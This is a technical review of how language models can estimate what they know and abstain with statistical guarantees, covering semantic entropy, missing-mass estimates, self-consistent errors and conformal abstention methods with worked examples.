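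The ordinary effective sample size was a poor guide to the number of labels required. In one family of 640 simulated situations, its rank correlation with that number was 0.03, while a version computed only over released answers had a correlation of 0.94. Large weights do less harm if they fall on questions that the system declines to answer. In a second family, the correlation was only 0.50, partly because many cases hit the limit on sample size.

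In the one test on real data, Liu and colleagues calibrated on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, and moved to NewsQA, which contains questions about news stories. They required a selective risk of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%. The procedure refused a certificate in all 1,000 resamples for each of the two models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Neither model appears to have been able to meet both requirements. On 4,212 test questions whose labels the procedure had not used, the highest answer rate compatible with 10% risk was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Using the estimates without a margin would have certified Llama in 999 of the 1,000 resamples, with an actual selective risk of about 28%.

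The refusals were therefore justified, but the procedure also refused in nearly all the simulated settings where known weights would have been enough. The company cannot tell from a refusal alone whether its target is impossible or it has too little data. Fresh labels from the new distribution (about 300 in the earlier calculation) would help it find out, and they would usually cost less than the data needed to do without them.

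## Estimating the knowledge boundary from sampled answers (2022 to 2026)

The certificates so far take the score as given, but a bad score can leave the company with a system that answers almost nothing. For a language model, the easiest way to get a score is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. How well this works depends on how agreement relates to correctness, and therefore on what it means for a model to know an answer.

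### The boundary of a policy

For a question $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that an answer drawn from the policy is correct:

$$p(x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(0\mid x,a).$$

The knowledge boundary at level $\tau$ separates the questions with $p(x)>\tau$ from all others. If the company knew $p(x)$ and answered only the questions with $p(x)>0.9$, each released answer would have less than a 10% chance of being wrong, so the selective risk would meet the target. This is Chow's reject rule with $d=1-\tau$, applied to a sampled answer instead of the most likely one.

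The boundary is defined for a particular policy, so it moves when the policy changes, such as when the temperature is lowered. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives the right year with probability 60% and one particular wrong year with probability 40%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are proportional to the squares of these, so they become 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the model always gives the likelier year, so $p(x)$, the probability of a right answer, is 1. If the right year had started at 40%, the same changes would have taken $p(x)$ to 31% and then to 0. Releasing the majority answer from 11 samples instead of a single random answer also changes the policy, and it raises a 60% chance of being right to 75%.

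The effect of the prompt depends on the model. The swing of 16 percentage points in Know2Guess came from a model with 8 billion parameters. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tried three very different prompts on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for variation, and a model can get the same score with different questions right. Turning off the reasoning that a model writes before it answers had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 8 points. Small tests can also show false prompt effects. One 8-billion-parameter model ranged from 53% to 70% across the prompts on a test of 77 questions, but only from 62% to 63% on the 1,037.

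Further training moves the boundary too, which is why Zhou and Cheng sampled new answers to their stored questions after each round.

### Other definitions of what a model knows

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) represents a fact as a set of question-and-answer pairs that word it differently, and defines three boundaries, each inside the next. A fact lies within the outward boundary if the model gives the right answer a probability above a threshold for every tested wording. It lies within the parametric boundary if at least one wording, tested or not, meets that threshold. The universal boundary contains all human knowledge that such pairs can express. Facts inside the parametric boundary but outside the outward boundary are "prompt-sensitive", meaning that the model answers correctly only if the question is worded the right way. The outward boundary is close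 to $p(x)>\tau$, checked under several prompts. Testing cannot show that a fact lies outside the parametric boundary, because an untested wording might still meet the threshold.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking instead. They take all pairs of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer, and measure how often a score puts the correct one higher. The score may use the model's output probabilities or its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about subjects such as authors and record labels. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states ranked answers better than any score based on output probabilities. The average relative improvement was 40%, but it varied from model to model, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

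The two definitions can disagree completely. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For a single question, that result puts $p(x)$ below 0.3% with 95% confidence. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate after Gekhman and colleagues added it to the list by hand. Because the trained classifier contributes to this ranking, it is debatable how much of the knowledge belongs to the model alone. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for the same gap without a classifier. It supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model complete the rest, with wrong first tokens as a control. It also cites a 2026 finding by Calderon and colleagues that frontier models are limited by recall, not storage.

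*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) describes the boundary through examples, training an agent to generate questions that a model can answer confidently and questions that it cannot. These questions could show the company where its model is weak, but they could not serve as a calibration sample, because the agent picks them by their position relative to the boundary and not by how often staff ask them.

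The relevant definition for the company is $p(x)$, because its staff receive the answers the policy produces. Hidden knowledge matters to the company only because it suggests that a better way of sampling answers might exist.

### With and without reference answers

If the company knows the right answer to a question, it can estimate $p(x)$ as the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. For a fixed question, repeated answers are independent draws from $\pi(a\mid x)$, so the number of correct ones has a binomial distribution. Repeated answers are dependent when the company pools them across questions.

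Suppose none of 20 answers is correct. The upper 95% bound on $p(x)$ is the value at which 20 misses in a row would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 13.9\%.$$

Dong and Shinnou (2026) write the same Clopper–Pearson bound as a quantile of a Beta distribution in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*.

Ten answers give much less information about $p(x)$. It could be as high as 26% if none is correct, and as low as 74% if all ten are. If seven are correct, the 90% confidence interval runs from 39% to 91%. To show with 95% confidence that $p(x)$ is at least 90%, the company would again need 29 answers without an error. It should also be wary of labelling every question with ten correct answers as known, because a question with $p(x)=0.8$ gets ten out of ten about one time in nine.

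When staff ask a new question, the company has no reference answer and must judge the model's sampled answers by how well they agree with each other. Dong and Shinnou stress that such agreement scores are heuristic, and that a guarantee requires a threshold set on labelled answers.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose an employee asks when a subsidiary was founded, and the model gives these ten answers.

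| Answer | Times |
|---|---|
| "1998" | 3 |
| "In 1998" | 2 |
| "It was founded in 1998" | 1 |
| "1989" | 2 |
| "1996" | 1 |
| "2001" | 1 |

The simplest measure is the majority share, the fraction of answers that match the most common one. It is 30% if the full text must match exactly and 60% if only the year must match. Many papers call this measure self-consistency, after a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that the method was originally meant to raise accuracy by majority vote and was only later used to measure confidence. The range of possible values depends on the type of question. With four options, the majority share cannot fall below 25%, even if the answers are random.

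Years are easy to match, but most free-form answers need a rule for deciding when two texts mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. They check this with a small language model trained to recognise implication. On 300 answers they labelled by hand, the model was right 92.7% of the time for one dataset and 95.5% for another.

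They then compute the semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over meanings $c$:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x).$$

In the example, the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy with natural logarithms is 1.09, about the same as for three equally likely years. Without grouping, the six different texts would give 1.70. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all have different meanings.

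The shares can come from counts, as here, or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. For probabilities, Kuhn and colleagues give an estimator that averages $-\log p(c\mid x)$ over the groups. If each group counts once in that average, rare meanings get too much weight. In their illustration, with 90% of the probability on Paris and 10% on London, the entropy is 0.33 but the average over the two groups is 1.20. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objects more generally that the measure lacked a proper theoretical basis, and derives it afresh. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that using counts worked about as well as using probabilities. They also report a grouping error in which their method separated "1998" from "1 October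 1998" and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Neither measure allows for answers that the model could give but has not given yet. Their total probability is the missing mass, and a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, the Good–Turing estimator, estimates it from the answers at hand. Set one of the ten answers aside and ask whether its meaning occurs among the other nine. It fails to occur only for meanings that the model gave once, here 1996 and 2001. With $f_1$ such meanings among $n$ answers, the estimate is

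$$\widehat{M}=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{2}{10}=20\%.$$

So there is roughly a one in five chance that the next answer will name a year not yet on the list. The formula actually estimates the chance that the tenth answer differs from the first nine, which is slightly higher. The estimate is crude with only ten answers. It is zero when all ten agree, but a model that gives some other answer 20% of the time will still produce ten identical answers about one time in nine.

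The three measures describe different properties of the sampled answers. If the model had said 1998 six times and 1989 four times, the majority share would still be 60%, but the entropy would fall to 0.67 and the estimated missing mass to zero.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use the missing mass to correct the entropy, which is too low on average when some meanings have not yet appeared. They multiply each observed share by $1-\widehat{M}$ and give extra weight to meanings that a small sample could easily have missed. In the example, this raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42. They also estimate the number of possible meanings as $kn/(n-f_1)$, where $k$ is the number observed, which gives 5 for the four observed years. The formula assumes that unseen meanings are about as likely as seen ones. They are usually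 rarer, so the estimate is probably too low.

They tested five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing estimates from ten answers with the entropy computed from 100 answers and their probabilities. A refined version of the correction had a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected formula for every model and dataset. For example, the error for Gemma 3 on biomedical questions fell from 1.79 to 0.69. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) refines the approach further and reports most of its gains at the smallest sample sizes.

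### Sets that admit an unseen answer

A conformal prediction set built from sampled answers cannot contain an answer that the model never gave. If the right answer is among the samples for only 70% of questions, no way of selecting from those samples can reach 90% coverage. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, solve this by adding a label that stands for all the answers not sampled. In this example, at least 20% of the sets would need that label to reach 90% coverage. A set that contains it is valid but tells the user almost nothing, so their method is designed to use it as rarely as possible.

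The missing mass guides two decisions. One is how to divide a fixed sampling budget among questions. The best policy is to give each new sample to the question where it would reduce the missing mass most. Suppose one question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another has 20 equally likely ones. After two samples from each, a third reduces the expected missing mass by 1.6 percentage points for the first question and by 4.5 for the second, so the next sample should go to the second.

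The other decision is when to include "everything else", and the method bases it on an estimate of the missing mass. Noorani and colleagues derive both rules by assuming that the model draws its answers from the true distribution of correct ones. No real model does, but the coverage guarantee still holds because they calibrate the final sets on labelled questions. A badly wrong assumption only makes the sets less informative. On three open-ended tasks and two language models, their sets included "everything else" much less often than those of earlier methods. Their guarantee, like any guarantee on set coverage, does not bound the selective risk.

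### Errors that repeat

Suppose the subsidiary was founded in 1998 and the model answers 1989 in all ten samples. The majority share is 100%, the entropy is 0 and the estimated missing mass is 0, just as they would be if it had answered 1998 every time. All three measures depend only on $\pi(a\mid x)$, not on the marking rule $r$, so more samples would not reveal the error.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say the method does not help with systematic errors, such as common misconceptions learned in training. Their main metric is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 for an uninformative score. Across 30 combinations of task and model, with models of up to 70 billion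 parameters, semantic entropy from ten answers averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Since the tests included errors of every kind, most of those models' errors must have been confabulations.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's most likely answer and that answer is wrong. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on science and trivia questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent ones stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Checking whether sampled answers agree therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's errors.

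For four models, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second range follows almost entirely from the definition of self-consistent errors, because errors selected for perfect agreement have an entropy near zero and correct answers can't have much lower entropy. The new information about models is in the finding on frequency.

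Tan and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on the model's hidden states. These did better than agreement, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, and adding the hidden states of a second model raised this to between 0.79 and 0.93. The second model helps because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. But these classifiers need labelled answers for training and access to a model's hidden states, which many operators do not have.

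Training can make agreement less informative without changing accuracy. Suppose a model's most common answer to each of two questions makes up 60% of its samples. That answer is right for the first question and wrong for the second, where the other 40% of samples are right. If training raises both majority shares to 95%, average accuracy stays at 50%, but the model now gives the same wrong answer to the second question 95% of the time.

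In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured this narrowing on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten sampled answers fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B, and on 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions and user preferences. In another model, the share of questions with a single group rose from 0% for the base version to 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect varied widely between models and was only 0.5% for one of them, so it depends on how developers train the model.

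The size of the effect also depends on the grouping rule. In Liu's main experiment, 40% of questions had a single group when answers were grouped by shared word pairs, and 79% did when they were grouped by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 helped little, reducing the share under the word-pair rule from 62% to 38%.

When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero, so it cannot rank such questions. Liu found that token entropy still carried some information on them, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across all TruthfulQA questions, token entropy was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, but it reached 0.72 on grade-school mathematics. Using it to answer only half of the mathematics questions raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

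### Agreement on hard questions

Ding ran the largest recent test of agreement among sampled answers as a measure of confidence. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 265,000 answers from three models of the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The share of answers that matched the majority answer correlated weakly with whether that answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

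| Model | Average majority share | Majority answer right | Results with a share of 80% or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's sampled answers agreed with each other most, but it was no more accurate than the middle model. If the company released every GPT-4.1 answer with at least 80% agreement, nearly half would be wrong. A stricter cut-off would not remove the errors where all the sampled answers agree. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every participant's run. A threshold search for a selective risk of 10% would probably lead to abstaining on nearly every question.

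Some of the agreement between samples was on an option's position rather than its content. Ding reshuffled the four options on 48 questions and sampled again. The majority answer had the same content under every order on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. An operator can avoid this false agreement by shuffling the options between samples, so that a preference for one letter produces disagreement.

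A smaller check on three Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions, showed a similar pattern. Opus 4.7 had an average majority share of 94%, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong, and its rank correlation of 0.74 shows that agreement can be quite informative for some models. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, which is more than expected by chance. Agreement between two models can therefore reflect a shared mistake or a wrong answer key. These results are compatible with the 9.6% reported by Tan and colleagues, who asked open questions and counted only errors that both models repeated every time.

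These numbers may not hold in other settings. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, although agreement was again higher at equal accuracy in a small replication with recorded versions. Some GPQA questions seem to have wrong reference answers. Unlike most leading models today, the GPT-4.1 models do not reason at length before answering. On Ku's much easier law questions, taking the majority of five answers did not meaningfully change the accuracy of reasoning models, which were already right nearly every time.

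Agreement among sampled answers was more useful for saving computation. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) distinguishes an AUROC pooled over all questions from one computed within each question and then averaged. The pooled AUROC also rewards a score for separating hard questions from easy ones, and only the within-question AUROC predicts whether weighting the votes by the score will improve a majority answer. Semantic entropy gives the same value to all ten answers to a question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, but the company can still use it to decide which questions to leave unanswered. A selective predictor that releases one answer per question needs a score that compares well across questions, and a high within-question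 AUROC does not show that a score does this.

### Testing the boundary with questions that may have leaked

A model may have seen public test questions and their answers during training. On those questions $p(x)$ can be close to 1, while new questions of the same difficulty lie outside the boundary. A boundary estimated from leaked questions would therefore be too wide for the questions the company's staff ask. Ku avoided this by using a test released in April 2025, after the training cutoffs of all eight models, but the test had only 77 questions.

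Meng and colleagues built Know2Guess to test the knowledge boundary using questions with and without supported answers, while tracking the risk of contamination. It has 1,200 questions in four zones. The first zone contains better-known public questions, the second contains lesser-known ones, and the third contains public questions reworded to include a distraction or a detour. The 240 questions in the fourth zone have no supported answer, because they concern invented names, combine real elements in an undocumented way, or leave out information needed for a unique answer. Each public question is tagged as having a low, medium or high risk of contamination, based on its phrasing, how well known its subject is, and how stereotyped its answer is. Of the 867 public test questions, 531 are tagged high-risk. Comparisons between matched high-risk and low-risk questions, and scores that exclude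 the high-risk questions, indicate how much contamination might affect the results. The tags are guesses and cannot prove that a model trained on a given question.

Results for three of the nine models show why a benchmark has to score both sides.

| Model | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |
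| Qwen3 8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |

Qwen3 8B declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5 9B had the best combined score of the nine models.

Meng and colleagues report that a simple classifier that saw only words and letter sequences, and had no knowledge of the subjects, distinguished the unanswerable questions from the others with an AUROC of 0.98, partly from words such as "observatory" and "composer". A model could therefore decline these questions because of their wording, without detecting that it lacked the answer. All the models answered at temperature 0, where $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1 and repeated samples would be identical, so the results do not show whether agreement among sampled answers would have found the same boundary.

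## Guarantees for language models that may abstain (2023 to 2026)

An agreement score only ranks a model's answers. Since 2023, researchers have combined such scores with guarantees that hold for independent calibration answers, so that a language model can abstain with a proven limit on its errors. These methods bound the probabilities of different events, so a 90% guarantee from one can be much less useful to the company's staff than a 90% guarantee from another.

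### Sets of sampled answers

In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach and colleagues let the model return a set of candidate answers. Their method draws answers one at a time, skips those that are of low quality or nearly repeat an earlier one, and stops when the set looks good enough. The operator chooses the three thresholds for these steps by applying Learn Then Test to independent labelled questions. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of the calibration samples that could be drawn, the set for a new question then contains at least one acceptable answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

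The method can return an acceptable answer only if the model generates one. Suppose the method draws at most 20 answers per question and, for 15% of questions, all 20 are wrong. No choice of thresholds can then reach a 90% target, so the tests should reject every setting, leaving the operator with none to use. At an 80% target, some settings may pass, but staff who ask one of the 15% of questions get a set of wrong answers without warning.

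Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* that even when the set contains the right answer, someone must still pick an answer from it, which can introduce a selection bias. The guarantee covers only the set, so it does not limit selective risk.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful parts of a single response. A language model splits the response into separate claims, and the method deletes every claim that scores below a threshold.

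Suppose a reply about a subsidiary contains five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the claim at 0.8 is false. The lowest threshold that removes the false claim is just above 0.8, which also deletes the true claims at 0.7 and 0.6. This threshold becomes the reply's calibration value. Split conformal prediction then works as before. With 200 calibration questions and an error limit of 10%, the threshold for new replies is the 181st smallest calibration value.

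If the questions, with their responses and marks, are exchangeable, the remaining text contains a false claim with probability at most 10%, on average over calibration samples. An empty reply counts as error-free, so the guarantee holds even if the model gets every claim wrong. The guarantee therefore bounds a form of joint risk. If the method deletes everything on half of the questions, one in five of the replies that still contain text could include a false claim.

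*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of this method. First, the guarantee holds only on average over questions, and Cherian and colleagues found that filtered replies were much less reliable on subjects that are probably rare in the model's training data. Second, the filter deletes too many claims. On medical questions at the 90% level, it kept an average of 24% of the claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's score, and 39% with a combination of four scores that Cherian and colleagues trained.

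To make the guarantee hold within groups of questions, such as tax and holidays, the method lets the threshold depend on the group. It fits the threshold by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average, and includes the new question in the fit with a trial value for its unknown score. The groups may overlap. For a 90% guarantee in a group that overlaps with no other, the company needs at least nine calibration questions from that group. With eight, the rank formula requires the ninth smallest of eight values, which doesn't exist, so the method has to delete everything.

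Their other change is to adapt the level to the question. The method looks for a level at which about 70% of the claims survive, and reports that level to the user as a probability $p$ that the text contains no false claim. For every group $G$ and every range $I$ of stated probabilities, such as 70% to 80%, the method satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{no false claim}\mid p\in I,\;x\in G)=\mathbb{E}[\,p\mid p\in I,\;x\in G\,].$$

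A reply about the shingles vaccine lost nearly all its text at the 90% level but almost none at 63%. The stated probabilities for the medical questions ranged from 50% to 85%. The company gets accurate labels but no limit on errors, since a reply labelled 63% still has about a 37% chance of containing a false claim.

### Selective generation judged by entailment

Lee and colleagues control selective risk with a high-probability guarantee for independent questions. They build on the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv, which requires knowing whether each calibration answer is correct. Word-for-word comparison is too strict for free-form answers; for example, it rejects "Tom Felton" when the reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton". They instead count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference must be true if the answer is true.

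This definition ignores false details that the model adds. "It was founded in 1998 in Paris" entails "It was founded in 1998", so it counts as correct even if the company was founded in Lyon. The human labels could be looser still. One answer that Lee and colleagues list as correct gives the title of *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* as *The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button*.

Human labels are expensive, so their main method also uses questions for which it has a reference answer but no human mark. An automatic judge of entailment marks the model's answers to these questions. Among released answers, the true error rate is then

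$$\text{share marked wrong}+\text{share wrongly marked right}-\text{share wrongly marked wrong}.$$

If the judge marks 12% of answers as wrong, misses another 3% that are wrong, and marks 2% as wrong when they are correct, the true error rate is 12% + 3% − 2% = 13%. The method computes upper bounds for the first two terms and a lower bound for the last. Only the first term can use the plentiful questions without human labels, because the other two measure the judge's mistakes.

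On questions that people had typed into a search engine, with a target of 25% and 98% confidence, the semi-automatic method answered 73% of questions for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 16% of those answers were wrong. For the much smaller Alpaca-7B, it answered 32%, and 7% of those answers were wrong. A version that used only human labels had similar answer rates, 75% and 30% respectively, but the semi-automatic method used a quarter fewer human labels.

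The method releases a single answer, so a question the model never answers correctly counts as either an error or an abstention. If no threshold meets the target, the method returns the threshold with the lowest bound, along with that bound. The theorem then guarantees only the returned bound, which may be 35% when the operator asked for 25%. An operator who uses the threshold without checking the bound has no assurance that the target holds.

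### Conformal abstention

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal risk control to bound joint risk rather than selective risk, because selective risk does not necessarily fall as the threshold rises.

Their score is the match count, the number of other sampled answers that agree with a given answer. The system releases the answer with the most matches if its count reaches the threshold. In the earlier example, six of the ten answers gave 1998 as the founding year, so each of those six has five matches. To decide whether two answers match, the method prompts the language model itself to rate their similarity, given the question. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, so in the experiments the model gave one answer at temperature 0 and compared it with ten more drawn at temperature 0.9. The count can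 therefore take only 11 values, from 0 to 10.

In a variant called the expected match count, the operator asks the model in a single prompt how many of the ten answers agree with the first, then averages the possible replies, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. This takes less computation and gives fractional scores, but the operator needs access to those probabilities.

Conformal risk control then sets the threshold. With 200 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, it chooses the lowest threshold that releases at most 19 wrong answers. If the questions are exchangeable, this keeps the joint risk within the limit on average over calibration sets. The guarantee holds even when none of the sampled answers is correct, because the system can always abstain and an abstention does not count as an error.

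Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also derive a high-probability guarantee from the marginal one. The operator splits the calibration sample into parts, finds a threshold on each, and uses the highest. With three parts, the joint risk stays below 2.7 times the target with 95% confidence, or below 27% for a target of 10%. They left this version out of their experiments because it would abstain too often.

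All the experiments used Gemini Pro, a model from 2023, and two sets of questions, TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences. For TriviaQA, whose answers are short, an answer counted as correct if it contained at least half of the words in the reference answer. This rule made no mistakes on 100 answers checked by hand. The questions in Temporal Sequences are about when a person could have visited a place, and the model often gives long answers. The same rule made 13 mistakes in 100 on these, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Gemini Pro rate how similar its answer was to the reference. This method made 4 mistakes in 100 with the cut-off they chose.

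These mistakes weaken the guarantee. By the paper's calculation, the true error rate on Temporal Sequences can be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, so limiting measured joint risk to 5% guarantees only that the true joint risk is at most 10%. On TriviaQA, the true error rate can be up to 1 point higher.

The table gives the share of questions on which the system abstained when the calibration sample was largest (3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA). The last column is for the system that uses the log-probability of the answer as its score.

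| Questions and limit on joint risk | Match count | Expected match count | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 41% | 33% | 61% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 11% | 12% | 22% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 100% | 65% | 54% |

The rates are of historical interest, since current models make different errors. Match counts did much better than log-probabilities on long answers, but on TriviaQA with a 10% error limit, they made the system abstain on every question. Even the strictest threshold, ten matches out of ten, must have let through too many errors. Wrong answers with ten matches therefore made up about a tenth of all questions, and the score could not separate them from right answers with ten matches because ten was its maximum.

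Using the expected match count, the system did release answers on TriviaQA, but the results show that a joint-risk limit can be a poor guide to the reliability of the answers people read. With a limit of 10%, the system answered 35% of the questions and had a joint risk of 7.1%. Dividing the joint risk by the share of questions answered gives a selective risk of about 20%. With a limit of 20%, it answered 88%, with a joint risk of 14.2% and a selective risk of 16%. The released answers were less reliable on average under the stricter limit because the answers with the highest scores were wrong more often than the rest.

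Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested high-probability rules based on upper confidence bounds, and reported almost no difference from the marginal rule. Some of their figures do not fit the stated bounds. Even with no errors on 10 calibration questions, the 95% upper bound on the joint risk is 26%, so no threshold can meet a limit of 10%. Yet under one of these rules, the model answered about 80% of the Temporal Sequences questions after calibration on 10. With 300 calibration questions, the rule's average joint risk was 11%, above the limit. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a high-probability guarantee has little downside.

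### A guarantee on the answer rate and on correctness

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to joint risk because users can see whether the system has answered, as the company would. They offer two guarantees, one for the answer rate and one for correctness among the released answers.

The operator chooses the answer rate $q$, not the risk. The threshold is the $\lceil q(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest uncertainty score in the calibration sample, and the system answers a new question if its score is at most the threshold. If the questions are exchangeable and no scores tie, the answer rate averaged over calibration samples is between $q$ and $q+1/(n+1)$, by the usual rank argument. This part of the method is sound, but the guarantee on the answer rate would hold even if every sampled answer were wrong.

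For correctness, Xu and colleagues count the correct calibration answers, $c$, and find the largest share $1-\beta$ of correct answers that they can guarantee to pass the threshold. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{answered})\ge\frac{1-\beta}{q+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

The derivation treats $c/n$ as the model's true accuracy. Exchangeability implies only that $c/n$ equals the true accuracy on average over calibration samples, so $c/n$ from a single sample can be too high. $\beta$ comes from the same sample and has the same problem.

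Suppose the company keeps 120 of its 200 answers, 12 of the kept answers are wrong, and 150 of the 200 are correct overall. Then $1-\beta$ is 108/151, $q$ is 120/201, and the formula gives a correctness of at least 89.1%. This is just below the observed 90%, and the formula makes no allowance for chance variation in the calibration sample. If the true selective risk were exactly 10%, the formula would put it below 10% in about a third of calibration samples. For the same counts, the binomial test gives a 95% upper bound on the selective risk of about 16%.

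The inequality is therefore an estimate, not a finite-sample guarantee. This is easy to fix because the method sets its threshold without using the labels. If the questions are independent, the operator can leave out the answer that lies exactly on the threshold and apply the exact binomial bound to the others.

Xu and colleagues base their score on the layers of the model that are thought to store facts. They measure how much each layer contributes to the model's internal representation, how far it rotates that representation, and how closely the result points in the direction typical of correctly answered questions. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns these measurements into a confidence for each token.

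Xu and colleagues tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the score had an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.44 for semantic entropy. This suggests that the score can detect some errors that the model repeats in every sample. But the method needs access to the model's internals, and they used 80% of each dataset to build the score, leaving 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

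They report an average correctness of 75.0% over the six datasets, the highest of the methods they compared. This is a selective risk of 25%, but they do not state which answer rates the average covers. The automatic judging may also favour the models. A program first compared each answer with the reference, and two larger language models then reviewed only those it had marked wrong, so the review could only raise the measured correctness.

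### Screening out unfamiliar questions

All these guarantees require new questions to resemble the calibration sample. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, add a test that screens out questions that do not. The test compares the uncertainty of the new question with that of the calibration questions, through the p-value

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration questions at least as uncertain}}{n+1}.$$

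The system abstains if $p$ is below a chosen level, such as 5%. A question more uncertain than all 200 of the company's questions has a p-value of 1/201, about 0.5%, so the system does not answer it. If the questions are exchangeable, the system abstains on at most 5% of them.

Without a shift, the test weakens an existing guarantee only slightly. If a prediction set misses the correct answer with probability at most 10%, and at least 95% of questions pass the test, then the probability of a miss among those that pass is at most 10%/95%, or about 10.5%. The test doesn't restore a guarantee lost to a shift, because passing only means that a question's uncertainty is not unusually high, while the guarantee depends on how uncertainty relates to correctness.

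Suppose half of the new questions concern pensions, and pension law has changed since the model was trained. The model repeats the old rules with its usual confidence, so its uncertainty scores look the same as before and the questions pass the test. If the sets miss the correct answer on 40% of pension questions and 10% of the others, they miss it on 25% overall. No test based only on uncertainty scores could detect this, however many new questions it used.

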